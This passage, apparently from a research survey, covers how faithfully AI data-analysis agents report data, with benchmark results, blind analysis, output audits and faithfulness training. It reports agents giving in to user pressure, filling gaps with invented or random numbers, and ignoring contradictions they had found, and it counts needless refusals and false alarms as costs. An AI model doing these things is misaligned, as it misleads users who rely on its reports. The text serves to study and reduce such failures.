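A user's expectation can also be useful information. A user who knows that a clinic records missing ages as zero should tell the model, which would do a worse analysis if it ignored this. *AssistedDS*, a 2025 benchmark by Luo and colleagues, tests whether models can separate good advice from bad. It pairs data for prediction tasks with documents about cleaning the data, constructing variables and choosing a model, some of them helpful and some deliberately harmful. Models often adopted the harmful advice uncritically and made worse predictions, and adding helpful documents often failed to undo the damage.

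In a prediction task, an agent can test advice by comparing its accuracy on held-out rows with and without the advice. It has no such test for many claims about what a column means, so it may have to accept them and tell the reader that the result depends on them.

### Whether estimates or interpretations are the weaker point

Alizadeh and colleagues conclude that, in their setting, the bias is in interpretation, not estimation. The simulated employment trials seem to contradict this, since most of the estimates the agents reported were false positives. Much of the disagreement comes from what each study counted. Alizadeh and colleagues pooled every estimate an agent produced, which for Claude averaged 53 per run with the neutral prompt, while Gunsilius and colleagues scored only the finding the agent put forward. The pooled estimates can stay the same even when the agent changes which one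 it puts first.

The calculations were sound. When Gunsilius and colleagues ran the agents' chosen programs on new simulated data with no effects, 4.1% to 5.9% of the results were significant, about as many as expected by chance. The agents were weaker at choosing which result to report and deciding what it meant, so interpretation is clearly weaker than estimation if it includes choosing a headline result. But reading only the numbers doesn't avoid the problem, because the user's request may have determined which numbers were reported.

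Choosing a more capable model may not help either. *Intelligence Without Integrity* (2026) reports that the models best at reaching correct conclusions under neutral conditions were often the ones most easily swayed by pressure toward a particular conclusion.

A prompt can also lead an agent to make up individual numbers that it cannot calculate. *AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings* (2026) describes two agents that had correctly judged that they could not complete an analysis. When the prompt encouraged them to confirm the published results, both abandoned that judgment and filled the gaps with plausible but wrong outputs based on numbers in the published paper's PDF. The user had supplied those numbers, so the agents did not need to remember them.

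## Noticing when the supplied data are implausible

A model can describe a file exactly, without being swayed by its own expectations or the user's hopes, and still misinform the user because the file is wrong. Given the altered car file, such a model would report a correlation of +0.78 and never mention that the most powerful car now has zero horsepower. This failure is the opposite of substitution, but the knowledge of cars that could lead a model to write −0.78 is also what it needs to notice that the zero is implausible. Developers therefore can't fix substitution by removing a model's expectations, because a model without any would accept almost every file.

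### Kinds of artifact

Data artifacts differ in how much an analyst has to know to recognize them.

| Artifact | Example | What gives it away |
|---|---|---|
| Impossible value or placeholder | A resting heart rate of 220 beats per minute, or a taxi fare of −1 | Knowledge of realistic ranges |
| Mixed units or formats | Some distances in miles and others in kilometers | Values that are too large or small by a constant factor |
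| Contradictory columns | A taxi ride that ends before it starts | The logical relation between the columns |
| Bad join | Merging patients with their visits repeats each patient once per visit | More rows than there are patients |
| Stuck sensor | A thermometer gives exactly 21.4 °C for six hours | Real readings fluctuate |
| Imputed points | Cholesterol values from one study site lie exactly on a line | Real measurements scatter |
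| Conflicting records | The same product appears twice, with 43 and 25 units launched | Only one of the two numbers can be right |

The examples in the first three rows come from *RADAR* (Gu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), the cholesterol values from a July 2026 post by Posit, and the product records from *TrustDABench* (Shi, Liu and colleagues, 2026). Subject knowledge matters most for impossible values. An analyst can notice stuck sensors and imputed points just by knowing how measurements generally behave. In the cholesterol data, for example, several patients fall exactly on a line, which real measurements rarely do.

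An artifact isn't always a mistake. The imputed cholesterol values would do little harm if the file labeled them, but an analyst who counts them as measurements will think the relationship is tighter than it is. People can also plant faulty data. *Distributed Denial of Science* (Gyevnár, Kasirzadeh and Shah, 2026) showed that manipulated public datasets can mislead research agents.

### Repairing damaged tables

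Models did well on SleuthBench's data-quality questions, but those questions asked directly about a specific problem. RADAR tests whether a model handles data errors correctly when the question is about something else. Gu and colleagues recruited 12 data science experts, who found clean public tables and wrote questions about them, such as what the average taxi fare per mile was. This gave 53 questions about 27 tables. The team then wrote programs that damage a table in one of five ways: deleting values, inserting placeholders such as 9999, inserting extreme outliers, mixing formats, or making columns contradict each other.

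Each program produces a damaged table and a repaired one. The repair either restores a value from other cells, such as a body mass index from height and weight, or drops the row if the value can't be recovered. The model sees only the damaged table, but the correct answer is computed from the repaired one. A program changes at most 10% of the rows, but it always changes rows that affect the answer, so a calculation that ignores the damage fails or gives a wrong result.

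The same programs work on a table of any size, as long as it keeps the necessary columns. Gu and colleagues set each table's length at 2,000, 4,000, 8,000 or 16,000 tokens and its width at 5, 10 or 20 columns, then chose the number of rows that brought it closest to that length, so wider tables of the same length have fewer rows. This produced 2,980 test cases. The main comparison used 313 of them, all with 10 columns and about 8,000 tokens. The results table shows the percentage of correct answers when models could run Python.

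| Model (2025) | Undamaged | Missing values | Bad values | Outliers | Mixed formats | Contradictions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 100 | 51 | 55 | 83 | 79 | 41 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 85 | 74 | 55 | 65 | 74 | 45 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 85 | 40 | 47 | 65 | 64 | 48 |
| GPT-4.1 | 98 | 38 | 42 | 60 | 74 | 30 |

The prompt listed all five kinds of damage and told the models to watch for them, so an unwarned model would probably do worse. Contradictions were generally the hardest to find because a model has to compare several columns or rows. Without Python, accuracy fell to nearly zero on the longest tables. Models did somewhat better on wide tables than on narrow ones of the same length, apparently because they worked through the table row by row. With Python, table size made little difference.

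A correct answer doesn't prove that the model noticed the error. Gu and colleagues saw models run generic cleaning code, such as a command that drops every row with a missing value, without identifying what was wrong. Such code can still produce a correct answer when dropping the row is the right repair. With Python, o4-mini got 68% of those cases right, but only 45% of the cases where it had to work out the missing or wrong value from other cells.

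RADAR checks only the result after the repair, so it also gives full marks to a model that repairs the data without saying so. A model that reported the uncorrected result with a clear warning would score zero. These results therefore show how well models clean data and are only indirect evidence of whether they flag problems.

Zhang, Fan and colleagues ran newer models on the same 313 cases in August and September 2026 (*Understanding Errors in LLM-Based Question Answering over Imperfect Tables*). With Python, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash answered 60% correctly, GPT-5 Mini 57%, Qwen Plus 54%, GLM-4.5-Air 41% and MiniMax-M2.5 33%. o4-mini's results from 2025 average about 68% across the six columns above. This shows that a newer model isn't automatically better at this, but not that progress has stopped, because the newer test left out the strongest models of 2026 and ran DeepSeek with its extended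 thinking turned off.

### When the model knows where the errors are

Zhang and colleagues also tested whether finding errors is the main difficulty. In 154 damaged tables, human reviewers identified the cells that were wrong and relevant to the question. Three models then answered each question from the damaged table, from a copy with those cells marked as errors, and from a copy with the errors repaired. The table gives the percentage of correct answers when the models used Python.

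| Model | Damaged table | Errors marked | Errors repaired |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen Plus | 46.8 | 56.5 | 98.1 |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 25.3 | 33.8 | 92.9 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 47.4 | 58.4 | 97.4 |

Marking the errors added 8 to 11 points, which could be chance. Repairing them added another 39 to 59 points. The models could evidently do the calculations, but their repairs often differed from the reviewers' even when the errors were marked.

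Some of those other repairs may have been reasonable, because RADAR accepts only one answer and an analyst might drop a row where the answer key fills in a value. A user may also not need the model to make the repair, since someone who can look up the original records is often better placed to correct a marked cell than a model that has only the table.

How well models found errors also depended on where the errors were in the table. In a separate test, models read a table without running code and listed the rows with relevant errors. GPT-5 Mini found all of these rows 44% of the time when they were together near the top of the table and 61% of the time when they were near the bottom. Spreading the rows out lowered the rate by 8 to 16 percentage points, depending on the model. Moving or spreading out the rows doesn't change what the data mean. When models could use Python, the effects were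 smaller and could have been due to chance.

### Questions the files can no longer answer

Every RADAR question has an answer once the table is clean, but TrustDABench, from August 2026, includes questions that have none, so the right response is to abstain. Shi and colleagues started from answerable questions about spreadsheets and other data files, then altered the files. They kept an instance only if it was valid according to at least 90% of human expert votes. Of the 2,340 altered tasks, 1,205 test abstention, and their alterations fall into seven types.

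- Five remove evidence. They delete a necessary column (396 tasks), blank out necessary values (282), remove something needed only at a later step of the analysis (121), remove a whole file (32), or remove labels that show what the values refer to (18).
- Two contradict evidence. They give two different columns the same header (208 tasks) or add a second record that disagrees with the first (148).

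A language model graded the responses. A full refusal, which earns one point, gives the right reason and no concrete result. A partial refusal recognizes the problem but still offers a speculative or substitute answer, and it earns half a point. Anything else earns nothing. If F and P are the percentages of full and partial refusals, the score is

F + P/2.

The table averages the results from the two source datasets.

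| Model | Full refusal (%) | Partial refusal (%) | No refusal (%) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 16.5 | 15.4 | 68.1 | 24.2 |
| Qwen3.7-Max | 11.5 | 6.9 | 81.7 | 14.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 8.9 | 9.4 | 81.7 | 13.6 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 8.2 | 7.9 | 83.9 | 12.2 |
| GLM-5.2 | 5.1 | 7.9 | 86.9 | 9.1 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 6.2 | 2.6 | 91.2 | 7.5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 4.6 | 4.7 | 90.7 | 7.0 |
| Qwen3.6 27B | 3.7 | 4.6 | 91.6 | 6.0 |

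Across all the models, the pooled score was 16.5% when evidence was missing and 0.46% when it was contradictory. A likely reason is that code often fails when a column is missing but runs normally when a file contains a contradiction. In one task, Claude Sonnet 5 had to total the range hoods a company had launched. Two records for the same hood model and barcode range gave 43 and 25 units, so the correct total was either 1,151 or 1,133. Claude added both records and reported 1,176.

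Models sometimes noticed a contradiction and continued anyway. Shi and colleagues gave a second column in a staff evaluation file the same header as the first, "Total Score". GPT-5.5 compared the two columns and found that they differed in 399 rows. The software that loaded the file had renamed the second column "Total Score.1", and GPT-5.5 chose the first because its name matched the question. It reported an average of 3.93 and 58% high performers as if these figures were certain, although the other column gives 3.96 and 70%.

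Cases in which a model notices a problem and ignores it seem to be a minority. In one of the two source datasets, about 75% of the responses without a valid refusal gave an unsupported answer and no sign that the model had noticed a problem. The other 25% also include runs that ended without a usable answer, so that figure is not an estimate of how common these cases are.

The other 1,135 tasks rearrange the data or add distractions without changing the right answer. Adding rows that are not observations, such as totals or test records, hurt all eight models the most. Each of these rows has a label identifying it, but models often included them in the analysis.

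### Whether a clear caveat deserves more than half credit

Scoring partial refusals at half a point has little effect on the overall result. If they earned full credit, GPT-5.5's score would rise from 24% to 32%, and the pooled score for contradictory evidence would still be below 1%.

It matters more for deciding what a good response is. For the file with two "Total Score" columns, a useful response would give both averages and both percentages and ask the user which column is right. This response would report the data faithfully and flag the problem, but it would presumably earn only half a point, because it includes concrete results and so can't count as a full refusal.

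In other cases half a point is generous. One workbook had separate sheets for January to October, which Shi and colleagues merged into one without keeping the months. The question was which store had the oldest employees, on average, in each month. GPT-5.5 detected that the month was missing, grouped people by the month they were hired instead, and disclosed this. The resulting table doesn't answer the question, so it is useless to the user even with the disclosure.

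A full refusal can also be excessive. GLM-5.2 had to estimate how quickly carbon dioxide rose in four places over 15 minutes. The altered file contained a second, much lower set of readings for the final second. GLM-5.2 noticed the duplicate, fitted its lines to all 856 rows, and didn't mention the conflict in its answer. The benchmark treats stopping to ask as the correct response. But if the readings are evenly spaced, one conflicting row changes each slope by only about half a percent. Most analysts would report the slopes and mention the duplicate, so GLM-5.2's fault was not mentioning it.

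A better rule would base credit on how much the answer changes between the possible readings of the data. If it hardly changes, an answer with a clear caveat should earn full credit. If the readings give different answers, the response should list those answers. If no reading answers the question, only a refusal should earn full credit.

### Subtle artifacts in plots

In June 2026, when the best score on the original bluffbench had reached 73%, Posit (2026) warned that agents still missed subtle artifacts. The benchmark's successor, bluffbench2, tests whether agents notice them. Posit first tried the original trick in longer, more realistic sessions, but it mostly failed to mislead current models. Posit then reversed the trick. The model knowingly altered the data itself, but Posit secretly gave it a plot showing the original relationship. After reversing the horsepower column, for example,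 a model would still see fuel economy falling with horsepower.

Posit thought that models might overlook this, because they had just taken a step that should have had an obvious effect and would expect to see it. Instead, they reliably remarked that the plot looked as if nothing had changed. Models can therefore notice when a result doesn't fit their own previous step, which is useful for finding bugs. However, the plot presumably showed the relationship one would expect from general knowledge, so a model that recited the textbook trend without looking closely could have made the same remark. This makes the reversed test weaker evidence of careful reading than the original one.

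The final version of bluffbench2 has no trick of this kind. Each session imitates ordinary work with a coding agent.

1. The user makes a few short requests, such as loading a file or summarizing a column. The messages also contain automatic reminders like those that real harnesses add.
2. The user asks for a plot that contains a subtle artifact. The artifacts include stuck sensors, bad joins, swapped columns, differing units and points imputed onto a line.
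3. If the agent mentions the artifact in its response, it gets a full point.
4. If it doesn't, the user asks something like "what do you see in the plot?" Mentioning the artifact at this stage earns half a point.

The best models, Claude Fable 5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, scored 16%. Posit concludes that models still lag behind human data scientists, but it reports no human scores.

Agents sometimes added an unrequested fitted line and confidence band, and were then substantially less likely to notice the artifact. The line may hide the artifact; in the cholesterol example, it could pass through the imputed points. It may also give the agent an easy finding to report, so that the agent stops looking. But the agents chose when to add a line, so the plots with lines may have been harder in other ways. Adding lines to a random half of the plots would show whether the lines cause the problem.

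### Whether models fail to see or fail to mention

Posit believes the models mostly can't see the artifacts, rather than seeing them and choosing not to mention them. Its main evidence is that models usually mentioned artifacts that were a little more obvious. In an earlier version of one scatterplot, the suspicious cluster was slightly denser, and Claude Opus 4.8 consistently pointed it out.

That evidence alone doesn't settle the question, because a more obvious artifact is easier to see but also seems more worth mentioning. The scoring provides a stronger argument. Let f be the share of cases in which a model mentions the artifact unprompted, and h the share in which it does so only when asked. The score is f + h/2, so f + h can be at most twice the score. Even the best models therefore mentioned the artifact in at most 32% of cases. In at least 68%, they didn't mention it even when the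 user asked directly what they saw. If a model had noticed the artifact and was only reluctant to interrupt the work, it should have mentioned it when asked.

Poor vision doesn't explain everything, because the agents could also run R code. A few lines of code can find repeated sensor readings, duplicated rows or points that lie exactly on a line, without a plot. Failing to run such checks is a problem of behavior rather than vision. The TrustDABench failures also suggest a behavioral problem, since GPT-5.5 found the 399 differing rows with code and carried on. Better vision would probably raise scores on bluffbench2, but it wouldn't stop a model from setting aside a contradiction it has already found.

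Researchers could separate these explanations by showing a model the same plot in a new conversation and asking a specific question, such as whether any points lie exactly on a line. A wrong answer would suggest that the model can't see the pattern, while a right answer would mean that it can but didn't look for it or didn't think it mattered during the original session.

### False alarms

A model could improve its score on most of these tests by flagging more data as implausible. An analyst who flags everything isn't useful, so a fair evaluation has to count all four outcomes: implausible data flagged or missed, and plausible data flagged or accepted.

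| | The model flags the data | The model does not flag the data |
|---|---|---|
| The data are faulty | Correct warning | Missed error |
| The data are sound | False alarm | Correct silence |

False alarms matter most when errors are rare. Suppose, purely for illustration, that 2% of files contain a serious error, and that a model flags 80% of the faulty files and 10% of the sound ones. The share of its flags that are correct is

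(0.02 × 0.80) / (0.02 × 0.80 + 0.98 × 0.10) ≈ 14%.

Users would soon learn to ignore a model that often flags fault-free files. If it flagged only 1% of them, 62% of its flags would be correct. A benchmark in which every file is faulty can't measure this difference.

Every bluffbench2 case contains an artifact, so it doesn't measure false alarms. TrustDABench could measure them with its 1,135 answerable tasks, but Shi and colleagues count needless refusals and wrong answers together as failures. GPT-5.5 failed 13% of the altered tasks whose original version it had solved, compared with 9% for Claude Sonnet 5. GPT-5.5 also refused more of the unanswerable questions, so some of its extra failures may be needless refusals, but the published figures don't show how many.

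RADAR's undamaged tables test for one harmful kind of false alarm, in which a model "repairs" sound data and often gets the wrong answer as a result. On these tables, o4-mini answered every question correctly even though its prompt had told it to watch for errors. RADAR would not detect a model that gave the right answer but added a baseless warning.

Zhang and colleagues come closest to measuring this directly. In 13 of their tables, the reviewers found no error that mattered to the question. Zhang and colleagues told models to list a row only if there was concrete evidence against it, and that an empty list was acceptable. After inspecting each table five times in its original order, Qwen Plus had still listed at least one row in 8 of the 13, GLM-4.5-Air in 11 and MiniMax-M2.5 in 5. More inspections found more errors but also raised more false alarms. When Qwen Plus inspected five differently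 shuffled copies of a table instead of one, the share of tables in which it found every relevant error rose from 46% to 79%, and the false-alarm rate rose from 65% to 77%.

Thirteen tables are too few to estimate rates precisely. They also came from the damaged part of RADAR, so some of the listed rows may contain real errors that don't affect the answer but that a user might still want to know about.

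None of these tests seems to include the hardest case, sound data that look wrong. RADAR's undamaged tables are ordinary ones cleaned by experts. Testing the harder case would require a mix of surprising real results that later held up and artifacts that look equally strange. A model would be right to flag the real results as surprising and worth checking, but calling them errors would be a false alarm. Training that rewards flags also needs such cases, because otherwise a model can earn the reward by treating every surprise as a mistake.

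## Prompts, tools and audits that catch unfaithful reports

People who use a model through a website can't retrain it, but they can change its input, check its output and restrict the code it runs. Each measure catches different failures, and none catches all of those described so far.

### Hiding the result or the names

Physicists have long worried about analysts who work towards the answer they expect. Klein and Roodman, in *Blind Analysis in Nuclear and Particle Physics*, discuss four measurements of the speed of light from 1930 to 1940 that were all off by about 17 km per second. According to a later review, the investigators may have looked for errors until the result came close to the accepted value, and then stopped. Klein and Roodman add that nobody can prove this, since neglected flaws in the method could have had the same effect.

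Small choices can add up to a large error. In their numerical example, an analyst starts with 2,500 events and applies ten selection rules, each of which should keep 90% of them. If knowledge of the result makes each rule keep just 1% too many, the false signal is

(1.01¹⁰ − 1) × √(2500 × 0.9¹⁰) ≈ 3.1

standard deviations above the background.

Blind analysis prevents this by hiding the answer until the method is final. For a measurement published in 1932, Frank Dunnington asked a machinist to build an angle close to, but not exactly, 340°. Dunnington did not know the exact angle, so he could not calculate the result while he was still adjusting the experiment. MacCoun and Perlmutter (2015) argued for wider use of such methods in science. They saw two difficulties: hiding the answer without spoiling the analysis, and persuading researchers to accept a method that might deprive them of a result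 they wanted. Only the first difficulty applies to agents, because software can hide the answer from an agent without its consent.

Software could shuffle the outcome column while an agent writes and debugs its code, then run the finished code on the real file. If the agent has to name its main test before that run, it can't search hundreds of tests for a significant one. The agent could still misdescribe the result.

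Neutral column names hide what the data is about but leave the result visible, so the agent has little reason to expect a particular answer. *Variable names provide priors* (Ma, Chen and colleagues, 2026) measured how strongly names affect predictions. The researchers gave five models a few example rows generated from physical formulas and had them predict the outcome for new rows. One formula gave how far a beam bends, which depends much more on the beam's depth than on its width. The researchers then replaced the examples with ones in which the two variables had swapped roles. A score of +1 means that predictions followed the roles in the textbook formula, and −1 that they followed the swapped roles. After five contradicting examples, the median score was −0.86 with neutral descriptions but only −0.24 with the real names.

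That caution is often sensible for prediction. On 20 real datasets, column names raised the median R² (the share of variation that the predictions explain) by 0.34 when the models had five examples, and by 0.04 when they had 100. Hiding names therefore worsens predictions substantially when data are scarce. It does much less harm when code computes a correlation, which doesn't depend on what the columns are called.

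The greater drawback of hiding the names is that an agent can't recognize impossible values, such as zero horsepower for a car. A sensible procedure would have a blind agent compute the figures first and an agent that knows the names then look for problems. Software, rather than an agent, should insert the blind figures into the report, because in bluffbench the main model overruled a correct description from a second copy of the model that had ignored the labels. Renaming may also fail on famous tables, which a model could recognize from the values.

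### Tracing each number to its source

As an invented example, suppose an agent analyses the altered car file and writes, "Among these 32 cars, each extra unit of horsepower goes with 0.068 more miles per gallon (p = 0.001)." A check would go as follows.

1. List what the sentence asserts: 32 cars, a slope of 0.068, a positive direction and a p-value of 0.001. Record which variables, rows and units each one refers to.
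2. Find each value in the saved output under its own label. The regression of fuel economy on horsepower gives a slope of +0.06823, which matches. Its p-value is about 0.0000002, which doesn't.
3. Look for the source of the stray value. A second regression, which also includes the cars' weight, gives a p-value of 0.00145 for horsepower. Its slope is only 0.032, so the agent has combined the slope from one model with the p-value from another.
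4. Rerun the code on the user's file, then remove the file and run it again. If the code still prints a slope, it isn't using the file.
5. Correct the sentence, using the slope and p-value from the same model.

A program that only searched the output for matching digits would have accepted the sentence, because both numbers appear there. Agents' files contain so many numbers that almost any value will match one of them, so checking a number's label matters more than matching its digits.

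The check catches invented and misattributed numbers, and the fourth step catches most invented datasets. The check can't catch substitution in a sentence without numbers, such as "powerful cars use more fuel", unless someone also compares the stated direction with the output. It also doesn't show how many other tests the agent ran, unless the agent's full logs are available. *From FAIR to AWARE* (Kuznetsov, Pantiukhin and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment in which a model looked for planted flaws of method in automated research. The model was 55% accurate with the paper alone and 82% with the logs and code as well. The paper also warns that rerunning a pipeline reproduces its bugs.

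### Checking a statistic against its plot

A correctly traced number can still summarize the data poorly. *Do the Numbers Match the Plot?* (Fu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) presents EDAgent, a system that looks for such cases. It runs code to compute statistics, then names a possible reason each important finding could mislead, such as an outlier or a very small subgroup. It draws a chart that would expose the problem, and a model compares the chart with the finding. The model then keeps, qualifies or reconsiders the interpretation, and the system records why.

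In one case, the correlation between horsepower and sales among passenger cars was −0.34. The chart showed a Dodge Viper far from the other cars, with about 450 horsepower and low sales, so EDAgent warned that this one car might be responsible for the correlation. In another, the average house price rose from 4.95 million for three bedrooms to 5.73 million for four, but the medians rose less because a few expensive houses had raised the averages.

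Fu and colleagues ran the system on 87 public datasets and had GPT-5.1 grade each report once. It gave full marks to 93.1% of the reports for checking statistics against charts, 87.4% for factual accuracy and 52.9% for mentioning important problems with the data. These grades are weak evidence because GPT-5.1 also wrote the system's plotting code and compared the charts with the findings. The study also tested no competing system, and the grader saw only a sample of information about each dataset. The low score for data problems seems the most informative, because a model grading a system it is part of is more likely to be too generous than too harsh.

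EDAgent also can't act on what it finds. It recommended recomputing the correlation without the Viper, which would take one line of code, but charts can't trigger new calculations in the current version.

The method would probably not catch the errors in bluffbench. If a model reads the expected trend into a plot that shows the opposite, the comparison will repeat the mistake. A program could guard against this by computing the slope for every plotted pair of variables and comparing its sign with the text, perhaps using a layer of precomputed statistics like SleuthBench's. This check would catch the misreading of the reversed car plot, but it would miss the raised block of scores in the study-hours plot, because that plot's slight upward slope agrees with the model's remark.

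### Rules that block invented data

Software can also block certain code from running. Kuznetsov and colleagues catalogued 28 incidents from four agent systems they had built for climate and environmental data. Several of these incidents led to new rules.

After failed downloads, agents filled variables named like climate-model output with random numbers. *CMIP-Forge* (Pantiukhin, Shapkin and colleagues, 2026) describes how one system now prevents this. A checker analyses the structure of the code before it runs, and blocks it if a variable with a name such as "awi_tos" (sea surface temperature from one climate model) gets its values from a random-number generator. Kuznetsov and colleagues report that the rule has already stopped real cases of this.

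During early development, they also found synthetic climate averages and made-up lookup tables that cited real datasets as their source. They banned all synthetic fallbacks. A tool that can't reach its source must now return an explicit failure and name what is missing, so "unknown" is an acceptable answer. This removes a pressure present in SciIntegrity-Bench, where the instructions forbade giving up.

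In a third incident, a climate-advice system stated that an inland city was "approximately 392 kilometres from the nearest coastline". The figure came from the model's memory, not the supplied data, and was roughly right, which made it harder to notice. Kuznetsov and colleagues conclude that every number needs a label giving its origin. A reader could then accept the distance as general knowledge without mistaking it for a measurement.

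Such rules act before a false result exists, and an agent can't override them by argument. But they catch only patterns that someone anticipated. An agent could give the invented variable a different name, or use a smooth formula instead of random numbers, as agents did in PRBench. Kuznetsov and colleagues recommend flagging fixed "result" values as well, but they don't report how often any rule misses a case or blocks legitimate code. They also warn against inferring rates from the catalogue.

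Rules against fabrication don't catch errors in real data. For more than two years, one system sent latitude and longitude to a biodiversity service in the wrong order and received species from the wrong part of the world. When a deep-sea fish appeared in an answer about an inland garden, the model wrote that it "signals proximity to marine systems", and this fluent explanation helped hide the error from reviewers. Checking whether the species could live at the location would have exposed it.

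Giving agents validated tools may work better than inspecting the code they write. Kuznetsov and colleagues cite a study by Zhou and colleagues in which models solved seven hydrology tasks on the first attempt about 5% of the time with free-form code, and 82% of the time when restricted to validated tools. Seven tasks is a very small sample, and a suitable tool may not exist for an unusual question.

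### Asking about problems before the work starts

Prompts can make an agent look for problems it would otherwise miss. Chen and Arifuzzaman tested this in *Dual-Axis Benchmark and Preventive Scaffold* on data preparation, where errors easily go unnoticed. In one of their files, each date has a single string of company codes listing the members of the S&P 500 stock index. An agent that reads only the first code in each string produces a normal-looking table that follows one company instead of the index.

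Their method, PRVR, has four stages.

1. **Plan:** the model reads the task and notes the goals, the likely files and the topics that the answer should cover.
2. **Run:** the agent does the work with this plan in its instructions, but may depart from it if the data disagree.
3. **Verify:** a model reads the answer, and a program checks the format of the output files.
4. **Resolve:** if the check fails, the agent tries again with corrections or the system alerts a person.

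They compared Claude Haiku 4.5 with and without PRVR in 39 task settings, with three runs of each. The table also includes a larger model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, without PRVR.

| Condition | Task score | Share of relevant caveats mentioned | Tokens per task (millions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku 4.5 alone | 0.71 | 0.74 | 0.32 |
| Haiku 4.5 alone, badly wrapped answers repaired | 0.74–0.84 | not measured | 0.32 |
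| Haiku 4.5 with PRVR | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.37 |
| Sonnet 4.6 alone | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.50 |

On average across the settings, PRVR used 1.36 times as many tokens as Haiku alone. In the second row, part of the gain in score comes from formatting. In 15% of its runs, Haiku alone submitted an otherwise acceptable answer inside an extra layer of formatting, so the scoring program rejected it. PRVR accepts such answers, which accounts for 48% of the gain. Planning accounts for 57% and the verify-and-retry step for only 6%, while tasks that got worse subtract 10%.

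The rise in caveats is more relevant to faithful reporting, and it also appeared when the prompt gave no hint of the problem (from 0.57 to 0.74). Some of the rise may also come from the repaired answers, because Chen and Arifuzzaman could not measure caveats in that condition. They detected caveats by searching for keywords, so a report that mentions more possible problems will match more keywords. They don't report false alarms. PRVR brought no gain for two weaker models, GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite.

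The verification step probably contributed little because it checked the answer and its format, not the data. Chen and Arifuzzaman suggest having it run small tests on the output files. A test that counted the companies on each date would catch the S&P 500 error.

*Inside OpenAI's in-house data agent* (Xu, Suresh and Tang, 2026) describes an agent that examines its intermediate results and can search company documents. If a step returns zero rows, the agent looks for the cause and tries again. When a user asked why use of one feature had fallen in December, it traced the drop to a logging fault that had begun on November 13, 2025. Each answer comes with a summary of the assumptions and a link to the query results, so employees can check it. This is the company's own account, and it gives no figures for how often the agent finds or misses such faults.

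Retrying whenever a result looks wrong carries the risk that physicists suspected in the speed-of-light measurements. An agent that searches for errors only in surprising results, and stops once the answer looks normal, will miss bugs that produce expected numbers. Retrying is safe when a query returns zero rows, since that usually means the query failed, but it is much riskier when the agent finds an unexpected correlation. Agents should log every attempt, including rejected results, and run the same tests on results that look right.

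### When every number is traceable and the conclusion is wrong

No check on the numbers would catch the error in one of the incidents that Kuznetsov and colleagues describe. A pipeline estimated climate change by subtracting a reanalysis (a reconstruction of past weather from observations and a model) from a climate model's projection of the future. Both datasets were sound and the subtraction was correct, but the difference included the climate model's own bias. The pipeline reported this bias as extra warming and as most of an apparent drying trend. The standard method is to subtract the same model's simulation of the past. An outside reviewer caught the error, and the files contained no warning against the comparison.

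Kuznetsov and colleagues propose attaching such warnings to datasets in machine-readable form, along with units, known faults and permitted comparisons. This would help with mistakes the data's owners can foresee. Retesting an explanation under changed conditions can catch some of the mistakes they don't foresee, if suitable data exist.

Neither would necessarily help with the car file. A rule that horsepower must be above zero would flag the current version, but it would miss the error if the faulty line had instead subtracted each value from 387, the sum of the lowest and highest horsepower in the original data. Every value would then lie in the normal range, the correlation would still be +0.78, and each number in the report would trace back to the file. The file would also give a Maserati 52 horsepower and a Honda Civic 335. An analyst would need the names of the cars and some knowledge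 of them to notice that, and a blind analysis would have hidden both.

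## Training models to report the data and flag doubts

Prompts and checks leave the model unchanged. Training could change its default behavior, but that training would have to teach the model to report data faithfully and flag doubts together.

Training a model only to report the data or only to flag doubts could harm the other skill. A model that learns to repeat whatever a file shows has no reason to question it, while one that learns to distrust odd files may start changing values that look wrong instead of reporting them.

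### Training on passages with substituted facts

Most research on training models to report faithfully uses text. For *Context-DPO*, Bi, Huang and colleagues (2024) built training examples that contradict what a model remembers.

1. They take linked facts from Wikidata, a public database. For example, the footballer Bobby Moore was a citizen of the United Kingdom, whose head of state is Charles III.
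2. They substitute false facts of the same type. Moore becomes a citizen of the United States, and its head of state becomes Željko Komšić, a Bosnian politician.
3. GPT-4 writes a passage about each subject, and the researchers swap the names in it.
4. They write two answers to the question of who leads Moore's country. The faithful answer reasons from the passage to Komšić, and the stubborn one reasons from the real facts to Charles III.

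The simplest way to use these examples is supervised fine-tuning, which trains the model to reproduce the faithful answers. Direct preference optimization (DPO) uses both answers. If π is the probability that the model in training gives an answer, and π₀ is the probability the original model gave it, DPO minimizes

−log σ(β log [π(faithful) / π₀(faithful)] − β log [π(stubborn) / π₀(stubborn)]).

Here σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. β controls how far the model may move from the original. The loss falls as the faithful answer gains probability relative to the stubborn one.

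The table shows how often each model followed the altered passage on questions that needed a single fact. The prompt used for the third column presented the passage as an opinion and told the model to use it.

| Model | Original | With prompt | Fine-tuned on faithful answers | Context-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 61.5% | 77.3% | 63.2% | 92.3% |
| Llama 3 8B | 35.8% | 32.7% | 36.9% | 69.7% |
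| Mistral 7B | 39.3% | 60.3% | 39.4% | 78.6% |
| Qwen2 7B | 24.0% | 58.0% | 24.8% | 74.3% |

Context-DPO clearly worked, while fine-tuning on the faithful answers alone had little effect. Bi and colleagues argue that a model learns the general rule better when it can compare a good answer with a bad one.

Plain fine-tuning gave a different result in *Teaching Large Language Models to Maintain Contextual Faithfulness via Synthetic Tasks* (Si, Zhao and colleagues, 2025). It raised Llama 3 8B's score on the same benchmark of altered passages from 58% to 70%, but lowered its accuracy on ordinary questions with search results from 45% to 21%. Context-DPO also had a side effect, lowering the model's score on a multiple-choice test of faithfulness from 52% to 38%. Learning to follow one kind of altered passage evidently doesn't guarantee that a model will use every kind of context well.

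Context-DPO's scoring also penalizes answers that flag doubts. An answer counts as faithful only if it gives the passage's answer without contradicting it or mentioning the real one. A model that wrote "the passage names Komšić, but the king is Charles III" would fail, although this is close to what a user would want. Bi and colleagues checked that training left the models' general knowledge nearly intact, using TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions. But that test supplies no passage, so it can't show whether the models still notice when a passage is wrong.

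### Rewarding short and long answers

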